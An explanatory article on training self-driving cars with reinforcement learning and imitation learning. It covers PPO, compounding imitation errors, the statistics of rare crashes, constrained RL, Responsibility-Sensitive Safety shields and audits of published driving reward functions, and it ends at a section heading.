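# Reinforcement learning for self-driving cars: learning without labelled data, and the problems of safety and reward design

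## How a car learns from examples and how it learns from rewards

A self-driving car has cameras, often together with radar and laser scanners, and a computer that turns their readings into steering, acceleration and braking. Engineers can write the computer's driving rules by hand, but traffic produces more situations than anyone can list. Machine learning replaces these rules with a neural network, which is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values. A training program changes those values until the network's output is good by some measure.

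Two training methods matter most for driving, and they measure the network's performance differently. In supervised learning, the training program compares the network's output with a correct answer, or label. When the label is what a human driver did in the same situation, the method is called imitation learning. Reinforcement learning has no correct answer to compare with. The network drives, nearly always in a simulator, a formula scores the result, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Somebody has to write that formula, and it needs facts about the road, such as where the other cars are and where the road ends, which have to come from somewhere. The common description of reinforcement learning as learning without labelled data is therefore only partly right.

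### States, actions and rewards

Both methods borrow their vocabulary from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes the model as a loop. At each time step, the learner receives a description of its surroundings, the state *s*, and picks an action *a*. One step later, it receives a numerical reward *r* and a new state. The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes this policy. The model requires the state to contain everything about the past that matters for the future. Real traffic breaks that condition because other drivers' intentions matter and no sensor measures them.

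The designer decides what counts as an action. The textbook suggests that a driver's actions could be movements of the wheel and pedals, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches or choices of where to go, and published systems define them differently. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, uses steering and acceleration. In *Bilevel Multi-Armed Bandit-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the policy chooses one of five points on the route ahead, one of five target speeds up to 8 metres per second, and whether to change lane. A conventional controller then calculates the steering and throttle.

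The return is the sum of the rewards over one drive. Most systems discount it:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no natural end, and it determines how far ahead consequences count. Lu and colleagues set it to 0.92, so a reward that comes ten steps later counts 43 per cent as much, and one that comes thirty steps later about 8 per cent as much.

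Sutton and Barto advise that the reward should express "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In their chess example, a program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them and still lose the game. Designers of driving rewards often ignore this advice because safe arrival is rare and comes late, and a policy that starts out driving at random may never reach it. They add reward shaping, which gives small rewards for behaviour they think will help, such as staying near the centre of the lane.

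### The two objectives

The simplest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, solves this problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,[\log \pi(a \mid s)]$$

Here *D* is a set of demonstrations, which are recordings of human driving split into pairs of a state and the action the driver took in it. Training raises the probability that the policy gives to the driver's action, averaged over the recordings. If the recordings show only where the car went, the actions have to be inferred from its positions. Lu and colleagues did this by computing the steering and acceleration that would have carried the car from each logged position to the next.

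The cloned policy chooses among 217 actions, which combine 31 steering values with 7 acceleration values. This makes driving a classification problem, like naming the animal in a photograph. The error on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the human driver's action. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over the 217 actions has an error of about 5.4, and one that gives the human's action a probability of one half has an error of 0.69. That error is the same whether the other half is on a slightly different steering angle or on an action that would drive the car into a wall.

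The reinforcement-learning objective has no human in it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

*R* is the reward function. The small π under the expectation marks the other change, which is that the average now runs over the states the policy reaches by its own driving. Cloning averages over the states that human drivers reached, so a cloned policy gets no practice in situations that only its own errors would produce, and small errors can compound. Reinforcement learning provides plenty of that practice, but it needs a place where the policy can make those errors safely.

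A reward also carries less information than a label, which identifies the right action among the 217. The reward scores only the action the policy took, so the policy has to try many of the other 216, including bad ones.

### How a policy-gradient method raises the probability of good actions

Several of the driving systems in this literature learn with proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed at OpenAI. It belongs to the policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters θ in the direction

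$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The sum runs over the *N* steps in a batch of driving. Without the factor *A*, this is the update for behaviour cloning, which makes the actions in the data more probable. Cloning weights every recorded action equally, on the assumption that the human was right. In PPO, the policy itself chooses the actions, and each one is weighted by its advantage *A*, which can be positive or negative.

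The advantage is how much better or worse things turned out than they usually do from that state. The value function V(s) estimates the usual outcome by predicting the return from state *s* under the current policy. After one step, the error in that prediction is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the new state. PPO adds up the errors from the following steps with shrinking weights, so a crash also lowers the probability of the choices made in the seconds before it. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built with the Chinese supplier Horizon Robotics, that splits this sum by cause. A collision with a moving road user counts only against the choice of speed, while hitting a fixed object or drifting from the route counts against the steering.

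In each round of PPO, several copies of the current policy drive in parallel for a fixed number of steps. The program computes an advantage for every step, makes several passes over this batch to adjust the policy, and then collects a new batch with the adjusted policy. Several passes over one batch can change the policy too much because of a few lucky drives, and PPO's distinctive feature is its guard against this. It tracks the ratio between the new and old probability of each action, and the objective stops growing once the ratio has moved by more than a set fraction ε in the favourable direction. OpenAI's teaching page *Proximal Policy Optimization* describes how, when an action's advantage is positive, the objective rises as the action becomes more likely, up to a ceiling. With ε at 0.2, an action that had a probability of 0.50 brings no further gain beyond 0.60 in that round.

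Limiting how much the policy can change matters a good deal in practice. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit. The unlimited version did worse than acting at random mainly because learning collapsed on one task.

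### One manoeuvre under both methods

In countries that drive on the right, an unprotected left turn crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow to hold that traffic back. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, list its requirements. The signal, if there is one, must permit the turn. The time until the oncoming car arrives must exceed a threshold, which grows in rain or darkness. No pedestrian may be in the crosswalk the car is about to cross. They give this turn the highest safety load of the 21 driving behaviours they describe. Peng and colleagues also rank it the hardest way through a junction without signals, because the car spends longer in the middle than it would going straight and changes direction while there.

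Behaviour cloning uses recorded left turns as its data. Each moment gives a state (the positions and speeds of the cars, the signal, the route) and the driver's action, such as holding the brake or pulling away. If the driver waited and the policy gave waiting a probability of 0.6, the error is 0.51, and training raises that probability.

With reinforcement learning, the car practises turns at a simulated junction instead of learning from recorded ones. Peng and colleagues filled theirs with a random number of cars that drove in aggressive, moderate or conservative styles and reacted to one another. Their policy could observe every car's position and speed but not its destination or intentions. It received a reward for finishing the turn, a small penalty for every step spent in the junction, and further penalties for collisions, running out of time and changing lanes. The reward for finishing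 increased with the number of cars, and the collision penalty increased with speed.

To illustrate the error signal with invented numbers, suppose that finishing the turn earns 10 points, each second loses 1 and a collision loses 50, with no discount. Turning at once takes four seconds and returns 6 points. Waiting for the next gap takes five seconds longer and returns 1. If the policy has so far done each half the time without a crash, its average return is 3.5. Turning at once then has an advantage of +2.5 and waiting has one of −2.5, so PPO makes turning at once more frequent. This continues until crashes pull the average down. If a crash comes two seconds into the turn, the two choices have equal average returns when about one immediate turn in twelve ends in a collision. No engineer would accept that crash rate, even though each of the three point values behind it looks reasonable.

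If the recordings include a human driver squeezing past an oncoming vehicle with 40 centimetres to spare, cloning makes the policy more likely to do the same, because the error contains no term for the distance between cars. If the driver braked hard at the last moment, the policy learns to do that instead. Training includes no near misses caused by the policy itself, because the policy does not drive during training.

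In reinforcement learning, what the car learns from a near miss depends on the reward formula. With the invented reward above, the near miss scores 6, the same as a turn with a hundred metres to spare, so the policy can learn that tight gaps are dangerous only from those that end in a crash. Lu and colleagues instead used a graded penalty, equal to the distance to the nearest vehicle minus one metre whenever that is negative. At 40 centimetres it takes off 0.6 per step. In their tests, this penalty and a similar one for the road edge together led to fewer collisions and road departures than a plain −1 for each such event. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) describes a penalty based on time, for a car that follows another towards a traffic light. The penalty grows as the time to collision drops below a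 threshold, and the collision itself scores −50. The left-turn planner in *Autonomous Driving at Intersections* (Shu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) does no learning and searches for the best action during the drive. Its reward adds 4,000,000 for reaching the goal and subtracts 4,000,000 as soon as another vehicle comes closer than a safe distance, which makes a near miss as bad as a crash.

A penalty for near misses may still be too small to change the car's choice. Suppose the car in the invented example spends three tenths of a second at a distance of 40 centimetres. At ten steps per second, the penalty used by Lu and colleagues deducts 1.8 points. Turning at once then returns 4.2 points, which is still more than waiting returns.

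Near misses are common enough that the choice of reward formula matters. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports on an automated vehicle making unprotected left turns in 266 runs without a collision and seven that ended in one. Its measures include post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving the point where the paths cross and the other arriving there. In most of the collision-free runs, the interval was above four seconds. In 13 of them, both vehicles were in the crossing area at once and happened not to touch, so the interval was zero, as it was in all seven collisions. A reward that penalizes only contact would give those 13 runs the same safety score as the runs with intervals above four seconds.

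### Open loop and closed loop

A recorded drive does not change in response to a policy's actions. If the policy outputs a braking command three seconds in, the recording at four seconds still shows the car where the human driver took it. Researchers call this kind of training or testing open loop. In closed-loop training or testing, the policy's action moves the car and the next observation comes from the new position, so an error at one moment carries over to the next.

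The open-loop comparison can rank plans in the wrong order. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), which announces a driving challenge run jointly with NVIDIA, gives an example from a human drive at 100 kilometres per hour. A plan that stays in the lane at 70 kilometres per hour falls about 8 metres further behind the recording every second, and its average distance from the human's path is 18.75 metres. A plan that keeps the speed but swerves 1.8 metres to the right, off the drivable surface, averages 0.90 metres, which makes it look about twenty times better. A score based on safety, comfort and progress reverses the ranking, with 0.70 for the slower plan and zero for the swerve.

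Behaviour cloning trains in open loop and reinforcement learning usually in closed loop, and it is easy to take the two distinctions for one. Lu and colleagues separate them in a comparison of methods, which in simplified form looks like this:

| Method | Recorded driving | Closed loop | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Expert | No | No |
| Adversarial imitation | Expert | Yes | No |
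| Reinforcement learning | None | Yes | Yes |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Any quality | No | Yes |
| Imitation and reward combined | Expert | Yes | Yes |

Adversarial imitation lets the policy drive in a simulator and trains it until its driving resembles human driving. Offline reinforcement learning applies a reward to recorded driving. So when a policy trained with rewards outperforms a cloned one, the improvement may come from the reward or from closed-loop practice. A fair test has to include a method that has only one of the two.

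"Closed-loop" simulators also differ in how realistic they are. Peng and colleagues simulated traffic that responds to the learning car. In the simulators of Lu and colleagues and of Gao and colleagues, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the learning car does. This is a serious limit for left turns, because an oncoming driver who would have slowed down keeps coming. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of their combined method and attributed 15 to this limit, with another vehicle hitting the car because the car had departed from the recorded drive.

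### Perception, planning and the three kinds of label

Driving software has traditionally had two main parts. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of things in the world, such as a cyclist 12 metres ahead or a red light. Planning uses that list to choose a path. End-to-end driving instead trains one network, or several jointly, to go from sensor data to a path. Much of the research on reinforcement learning concerns planning alone. For example, Peng and colleagues assume that the car knows the position and speed of every nearby vehicle, and Lu and colleagues' policy uses the output of Waymo's existing perception system.

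This division helps with the phrase "labelled data", which covers three rather different things.

Training a car's perception system requires annotations that mark vehicles and pedestrians with boxes, trace the lanes and record the colour of traffic lights. People make many of these annotations by hand or correct ones that software proposes, which is slow and expensive.

Imitation learning needs trajectories from human drivers. These trajectories are labels, since they are the answers the policy learns to copy, but nobody has to annotate them because the car records them while a person drives. Lu and colleagues used more than 100,000 miles of driving from San Francisco. Collecting such data costs what it costs to run the fleet.

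The third kind is a person's judgement of how good a piece of driving is. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a collection of rare and difficult scenes from Waymo, trained raters scored three possible paths in each selected scene. Each path started with 10 points and could lose points on five criteria. Such judgements are scarce. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), a study of a driving model that reasons in words before it plans, uses 478 scored frames from this collection, 120 for training and 358 for comparisons.

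In principle, a reward function removes the need for human trajectories, because the policy learns from scores instead of copying an answer. People still have to judge what counts as good driving, but instead of rating paths one at a time, an engineer writes a formula that sets how long a car should wait to avoid a given risk of collision. The formula then scores millions of simulated drives, including ones the engineer never imagined. This takes less work than rating each path, but any mistake in the engineer's judgement also applies to all of those drives.

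A car that learns from rewards still needs annotations for perception. A penalty for coming within a metre of another car, for instance, requires that car's position. In a fully synthetic simulator, the exact position and speed are already available because the program put the car there. Researchers call this privileged information, because a real vehicle has to estimate the same quantities from its sensors, using a perception system that in most cases learned from annotations. In a simulator reconstructed from real drives, the positions have to come from the recordings. In RAD, for example, the penalty for hitting a moving road user applies when the car's outline overlaps an annotated box.

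RAD also shows that reinforcement learning can still rely heavily on labelled data and examples of human driving. Gao and colleagues first trained the perception parts of the network on annotated maps and road users, then trained the planning part to imitate human drivers. They then began reinforcement learning, keeping the parts that detect lanes and vehicles frozen. Two of the four terms in the reward measure how far the car has strayed from the human driver's path and heading.

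Labels can also enter training through the choice of practice scenes. The reward used by Lu and colleagues contains the distances to the nearest vehicle and to the edge of the road, and no human judgements. But to find scenes worth practising on, they trained a classifier on about 86,000 hand-labelled examples to predict which scenes would end in a collision or a near miss.

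## Theory: why mistakes compound in copying and why crashes are too rare to learn from on the road

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that when small errors take a cloned policy away from the states in its recordings, the worst-case harm grows with the square of the length of the drive. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem, but it learns about danger from bad outcomes, and on real roads the worst of these are hundreds of thousands of kilometres apart.

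### How copying errors compound

A drive has *T* steps, and each step has a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst. ε is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. Recordings of the expert's driving are enough to measure ε. The survey *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) sets out the proof, which follows the policy up to its first mistake.

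Until that mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so the car is in a state the expert could have reached. The chance of a mistake by step *t* is at most the sum of the error rates at steps 1 to *t*. After the first mistake, the car may be somewhere the expert never drove, and the recordings give no information about how the policy will behave there. The proof therefore assumes the full cost of 1 for every remaining step. With *J* for the expected total cost of a drive, π* for the expert and π̂ for the clone, the sum over the drive is

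$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\varepsilon_i \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

At ten decisions per second, 100 steps are ten seconds of driving. If ε is 0.001, the chance of any mistake in those 100 steps is at most 0.1. One mistake can lead to up to 100 bad steps, so the expected number of bad steps is at most 10. If each mistake affected only the step in which it happened, the expected number would be 0.1.

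The figure of 10 is somewhat pessimistic, because a late mistake can affect only the few steps that remain. With the same error rate at every step, the double sum comes to about 5. But the growth is still quadratic. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a case in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous output. The paper's formula for that case gives 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 steps and almost 18 over 200.

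The same paper introduced the best-known remedy, DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert drives first and the program clones the recordings. Then the clone drives, and the expert states what they would have done in each state the clone reached. The program adds these answers to the data, retrains on everything and repeats. For a policy with error ε on the states it visits itself, Ross and colleagues prove that

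$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + u\,T\varepsilon$$

Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If *u* is 1, the example gives 0.1 instead of 10. *u* is small for a drift of a few centimetres, because a competent driver steers back within a few steps. It may be as large as *T* for pulling out in front of a lorry, and then the bound is no better than the one for plain cloning. Correcting the policy in the states it reaches itself therefore helps with mistakes a driver can recover from.

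### Does a longer drive have to make cloning worse?

The quadratic bound holds the error per step fixed as the drive gets longer. Foster, Block and Misra objected to this in 2024. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025), their result is that a longer drive may do no harm if training minimises the log loss, which behaviour cloning normally uses.

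This is because the log losses of the steps add up to the log loss of the whole drive. Training therefore limits δ, the chance that the policy departs from the expert at any point in the drive. If the total cost of a drive cannot exceed *R*, the extra cost is at most δ*R*. Longer drives also contain more examples, so for a fixed number of recorded drives δ need not grow with their length, provided the network can represent the expert's rule. In the example δ is at most 0.1, so the bound is 10 again if every step can go wrong separately (*R* = 100), but 0.1 if the only cost is a single crash that ends the drive (*R* = 1).

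This argument assumes that the policy can match the expert's action exactly, which is possible when the action is a word or a chess move. A steering angle is a real number, so a policy that outputs 3.02 degrees when the driver chose 3.00 has not matched it exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the drive, even when the expert acts smoothly and predictably and the vehicle is stable, meaning that a disturbance dies out if nobody touches the controls. At an invented growth rate of 5 per cent per step, for example, a deviation of one centimetre becomes 1.3 metres after 100 steps.

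The proof uses two imaginary vehicles that respond differently to the controls, each with its own expert. The demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell the two vehicle-expert pairs apart, but each expert's corrections steady its own vehicle and would destabilise the other. Any smooth policy that closely imitates the experts makes one of the two vehicles unstable. Applying no control would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either expert. In a simulation of such a system, a policy cloned with a squared-error loss drifted so far that random control eventually did better.

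A fixed grid of actions, like the 217 in Waymo's cloned policy, makes exact matches possible again, but human drivers do not steer on a grid, so rounding their actions adds error. Simchowitz and colleagues find other ways to limit compounding errors. One is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions before using new observations. Another is a diffusion policy, which generates actions from random noise and can represent several different choices. Ordinary cloning also works if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over the possible states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops chunking and the use of more widely spread recordings. Chunking delays reactions in traffic. At ten actions per second, a policy that commits to eight actions at a time goes 0.8 seconds without reacting to anything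 new.

The negative result also applies to offline reinforcement learning, so a reward alone doesn't stop errors from compounding. If the vehicle itself is unstable, no method that learns only from expert recordings avoids exponential error growth. None of these methods learns from the consequences of the policy's own actions.

These worst-case theorems do not predict how fast errors grow in an actual car. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a simulator built from real camera recordings. Further cloning reduced the average distance of one driving model, TransFuser, from the human path from 4.34 metres to 0.60, but its closed-loop score fell from 26.5 to 12.8 per cent. The same training improved a second model, VaVAM, on both measures.

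OPTED is a version of DAgger for a case in which no human could label enough states. Its expert is a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning in a simple simulator that draws no images and supplies exact positions. The camera-based student drives, and from each state it reaches, the expert drives on for a short stretch, which becomes the label. TransFuser's score rose to 41.8 per cent, although its path was now 1.67 metres from the human one, farther than after cloning. Its rate of at-fault collisions also rose, from 10.2 to 23.4 per cent.

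### Why rare crashes make a noisy teacher

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), of the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, describe the corresponding problem for reinforcement learning in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. In their example, a car is learning to overtake. An attempt ends in a crash with probability *p* and then scores −*r*. Any other attempt scores between −1 and 1.

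If a crash has probability *p* and penalty *r*, crashes lower the average score by *pr*. The penalty must exceed 1/*p*; otherwise, a policy can raise its average score by overtaking more often, even if it occasionally crashes. But the variance of the score is roughly *pr*², so a penalty of 1/*p* produces a variance of about 1/*p*, which grows as crashes become rarer and makes the score noisier to learn from.

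Human crash rates show how large these numbers are. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, cite an average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 vehicle-kilometres in the United States. Suppose that a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 829,000 points in a crash. For a car that crashes as often as the human average, the expected loss from crashes is then 1 point per kilometre, exactly what it earns by driving. The variance per kilometre is

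$$p\,r^2 = \frac{829{,}000^2}{829{,}000} = 829{,}000$$

If crashes are independent of each other, the standard error of the average score after *n* kilometres is the square root of 829,000/*n*. The car has to drive about 83 million kilometres to reduce this error to 0.1, a tenth of what it earns per kilometre. It would crash about 100 times over that distance, and a count of 100 random events is uncertain by about 10, or 10%. A penalty ten times as large would require a hundred times the distance for the same absolute precision.

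All this driving yields one number for one policy. A policy-gradient method needs more than that, because it must determine which actions raised or lowered the score, and it changes the policy after every batch. Subtracting the usual outcome, as PPO does, reduces the noise, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue this isn't enough here, because the estimate of the usual outcome would depend on the same few crashes.

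Near misses are far more common than crashes, so a graded penalty for coming close to other cars gives a policy something to learn from long before its first crash. But the designer has to guess which near misses lead to crashes. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, doubt that near misses and crashes stay in proportion in the difficult, rare cases. The rarity of crashes matters less at the start of training, when a policy crashes constantly, but becomes a serious problem as the policy approaches human performance.

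### How far a car would have to drive

Showing that a finished policy is no worse than human drivers takes less driving than measuring its crash rate precisely, provided that the car doesn't crash during the test. A car that crashes with probability *p* per kilometre completes *n* kilometres without a crash with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. If the car drives three times the average human distance per crash without crashing, we can therefore reject at 95 per cent confidence the hypothesis that it is worse than human drivers. For police-reported crashes, that distance is 2.5 million kilometres. A single crash during the test raises it to about 3.9 million.

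The distances are much longer for deaths. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on a study by the RAND Corporation, calculates that cars would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million kilometres) without a failure to demonstrate the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. The study itself, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, puts the distance at hundreds of millions and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles, depending on what a developer wants to show. It concludes that test driving alone cannot provide the evidence before cars go on sale.

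| Yardstick | Distance per event (km) | Event-free distance for 95% confidence (km) | Distance to measure the rate to within about 10% (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, San Francisco | 24,800 | 74,000 | 2.5 million |
| Police-reported crash, US average | 829,000 | 2.5 million | 83 million |
| Road death, US average | 148 million | 443 million | 15 billion |
| One death per billion hours at 30 mph | 48 billion | 145 billion | 4.8 trillion |

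The first row uses a crash rate that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues take from a study of human ride-hailing drivers. It is 33 times the national rate, so whether a car counts as safer than people depends heavily on which drivers, roads and crashes are compared. The last row is the target that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider necessary for public acceptance, a thousand times better than their estimate for human drivers. They took it from the standards for airbags and aircraft, and it isn't a legal requirement.

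Their paper adds that the kilometres driven in such tests may be easy ones, on empty roads, and that any change to the planning software can introduce a new failure, so in principle the count starts again from zero. Reinforcement learning changes that software thousands of times before it is finished.

### What a simulator solves

Because these distances are so long, the trial and error takes place in simulation. The simulator used by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues covers 7.2 million kilometres per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors and costs less than $5 per million kilometres. At that rate, the 83 million kilometres in the example take eleven and a half hours and cost about $400. Nobody is hurt in the 100 crashes, and engineers can start the car in dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur.

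Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that checking whether a simulator gives the right crash rate is as hard as validating the driving policy. Suppose a simulator predicts one policy's accident rate almost perfectly, but a new policy does something odd once in a hundred million times that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulated drivers do not get confused, the simulator misses the problem. This objection applies especially to reinforcement learning, which searches for behaviour that scores well in the simulator and may find behaviour that the simulator scores too highly.

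### Limits on expected cost

Safe reinforcement learning is the name for methods that treat safety separately from the rest of the reward. A common formulation keeps two totals for each drive. *J_R* is the expected return for progress and comfort, and *J_C* is the expected cost, for example the number of collisions. The designer sets a limit *d* on the cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

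Training programs usually solve this in its Lagrangian form, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

The program alternates between improving the policy with λ fixed and adjusting λ, raising it if the measured cost is above *d* and lowering it if the cost is below. The designer chooses an acceptable crash rate instead of guessing the right crash penalty, and people outside engineering can also discuss what rate is acceptable.

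In an invented example of such a limit, a car making a left turn gains 5 points by turning at once instead of waiting. Turning at once causes a collision once in a million turns, waiting never does, and the limit is one collision in ten million turns. The weight λ settles at about 5 million, where the two choices are equally good, and the best permitted policy turns at once one time in ten. This policy causes as many collisions as the limit allows, because the limit applies to the average over all turns and not to each turn.

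During training, nothing guarantees that the average cost stays below *d*. If the weight λ starts too low, it rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit. After training, the average cost is below *d* only if the optimisation has succeeded and the program has measured the cost accurately. Accurate measurement is difficult because crashes are rare. Measuring a rate of one crash per 829,000 kilometres to within 10 per cent takes 83 million kilometres. The result also depends on other drivers behaving on the road as they did in training. If real drivers brake later or leave smaller gaps than the simulated ones, the actual cost can exceed *d* even when the mathematics is correct.

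### Shields and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A shield is a separate component that checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that break a safety rule. The rule applies to every action, not just on average, and the policy doesn't have to learn it from crashes.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built a similar separation into their 2016 design. The learned part chooses what they call desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and for each other vehicle whether to give way, take the way or keep a distance. A conventional, non-learning planner then searches for the one-second path that best fits these desires. It rejects any path that leaves the road or comes close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time. They tested the system on a double merge, where cars from both sides have to cross over, but described the test as a demonstration and published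 no comparison with other methods. The system's safety depends on its predictions, since a car that does something unexpected can still be in the way.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, the subject of their 2017 paper, replaces the prediction with a limit on how badly another driver may behave. Its simplest rule concerns following another car. Let *v_r* be the speed of the rear car and *v_f* that of the front car. The rear car has a response time ρ, during which it may still accelerate at up to *a*_accel, and afterwards it brakes at *b*_min or harder. The front car brakes at *b*_max at most. The smallest safe gap is

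$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. For illustration, let both cars travel at 25 metres per second, or 90 kilometres per hour. Take a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of at most 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front one. The rear car may need 97 metres to stop and the front car 39, so the safe gap is 58 metres.

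When the gap falls below this value, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. After the response time, it brakes at *b*_min or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it stops first, it stays stopped until then. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. A safe gap must become unsafe before a collision can happen, and at that moment the remaining distance is, by definition, just enough for the proper response. The episode ends with either a safe gap or a stationary car that starts again only once the gap is safe, and the same reasoning applies to the next episode.

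When several cars are nearby, the shield calculates how much its own car may accelerate given each of them and takes the lowest value. This works only because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. RSS also has rules for cutting in, right of way, places with poor visibility and evasive manoeuvres.

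Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying the RSS following-distance rule will not run into the one in front as long as that car brakes no harder than *b*_max and does not reverse. If every road user kept to the full set of rules and assumptions, there would be no accidents. RSS cannot prevent every crash, however. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on every side, has no action that would protect it if one of them swerved. The shield also needs correct positions and speeds from the perception system, and brakes that achieve *b*_min on the road surface.

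RSS makes no assumption about how the policy works, so it can shield a learned policy both during and after training. A shield that is active from the start prevents the crashes its rules cover, provided the same conditions hold. However, the policy then does not learn to handle those situations without the shield, so removing it later would be unsafe. If engineers add the shield only after training, it cannot prevent crashes during training, and its interventions will be new to the policy.

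The guarantee holds only if the front car brakes no harder than *b*_max. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops within 31 metres, and the 58-metre gap is almost 8 metres too short in the worst case. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would remove this risk, but the safe gap would grow to 97 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic cannot flow normally under that assumption. They want regulators to set the value of *b*_max.

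## Audits of the reward functions researchers have written

A shield can block dangerous actions, but the reward function still determines how the car chooses among the rest. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues checked the reward functions in 19 research papers for basic errors. For nine of these functions, they could compare a drive that ends in a crash with a car that stays parked, and the crash scored higher in seven.

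### What a weighted sum commits the designer to

Driving has many aims. Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians would weigh these differently, and the weights may also depend on the region. Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so designers usually measure each aim separately and add up the results:

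$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

The ratio of two weights in a reward function specifies how much of one thing the car should give up for another, and it stays the same in every situation. Some published ratios are hard to defend. In the reward function of CIRL, a 2018 system, the car gains points equal to its speed in kilometres per hour every tenth of a second, and loses 100 points for hitting a pedestrian or another vehicle. At 60 kilometres per hour, it takes 0.17 seconds to gain back those 100 points. A reward function from 2020 deducts 50 points for a collision and the same number for running out of time.

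A weighted sum can also go wrong even when each of its terms looks sensible. Suppose the reward for progress is the fraction of the route completed. A taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway would then average 0.5, and so would one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, although Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second for their own commutes. A sum also cannot express a goal that is worth 1 if the car both arrives and avoids a collision, and 0 otherwise.

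Some of the aims are difficult to measure. Penalties for breaking the law, for example, can be fines, lost time or prison sentences. A passenger may be frightened when the car brakes later than they would have, even if the car was never in danger.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term of a reward function in money, so that all the terms have the same unit. Governments already put a monetary value on deaths. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. But a reward in dollars can still permit a lot of risk. Suppose a kilometre of driving is worth $1 more than it costs, not counting deaths. Driving then scores higher than staying parked as long as the car kills fewer than one person per 11.6 million kilometres, a threshold almost 13 times the US death rate.

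### The eight checks

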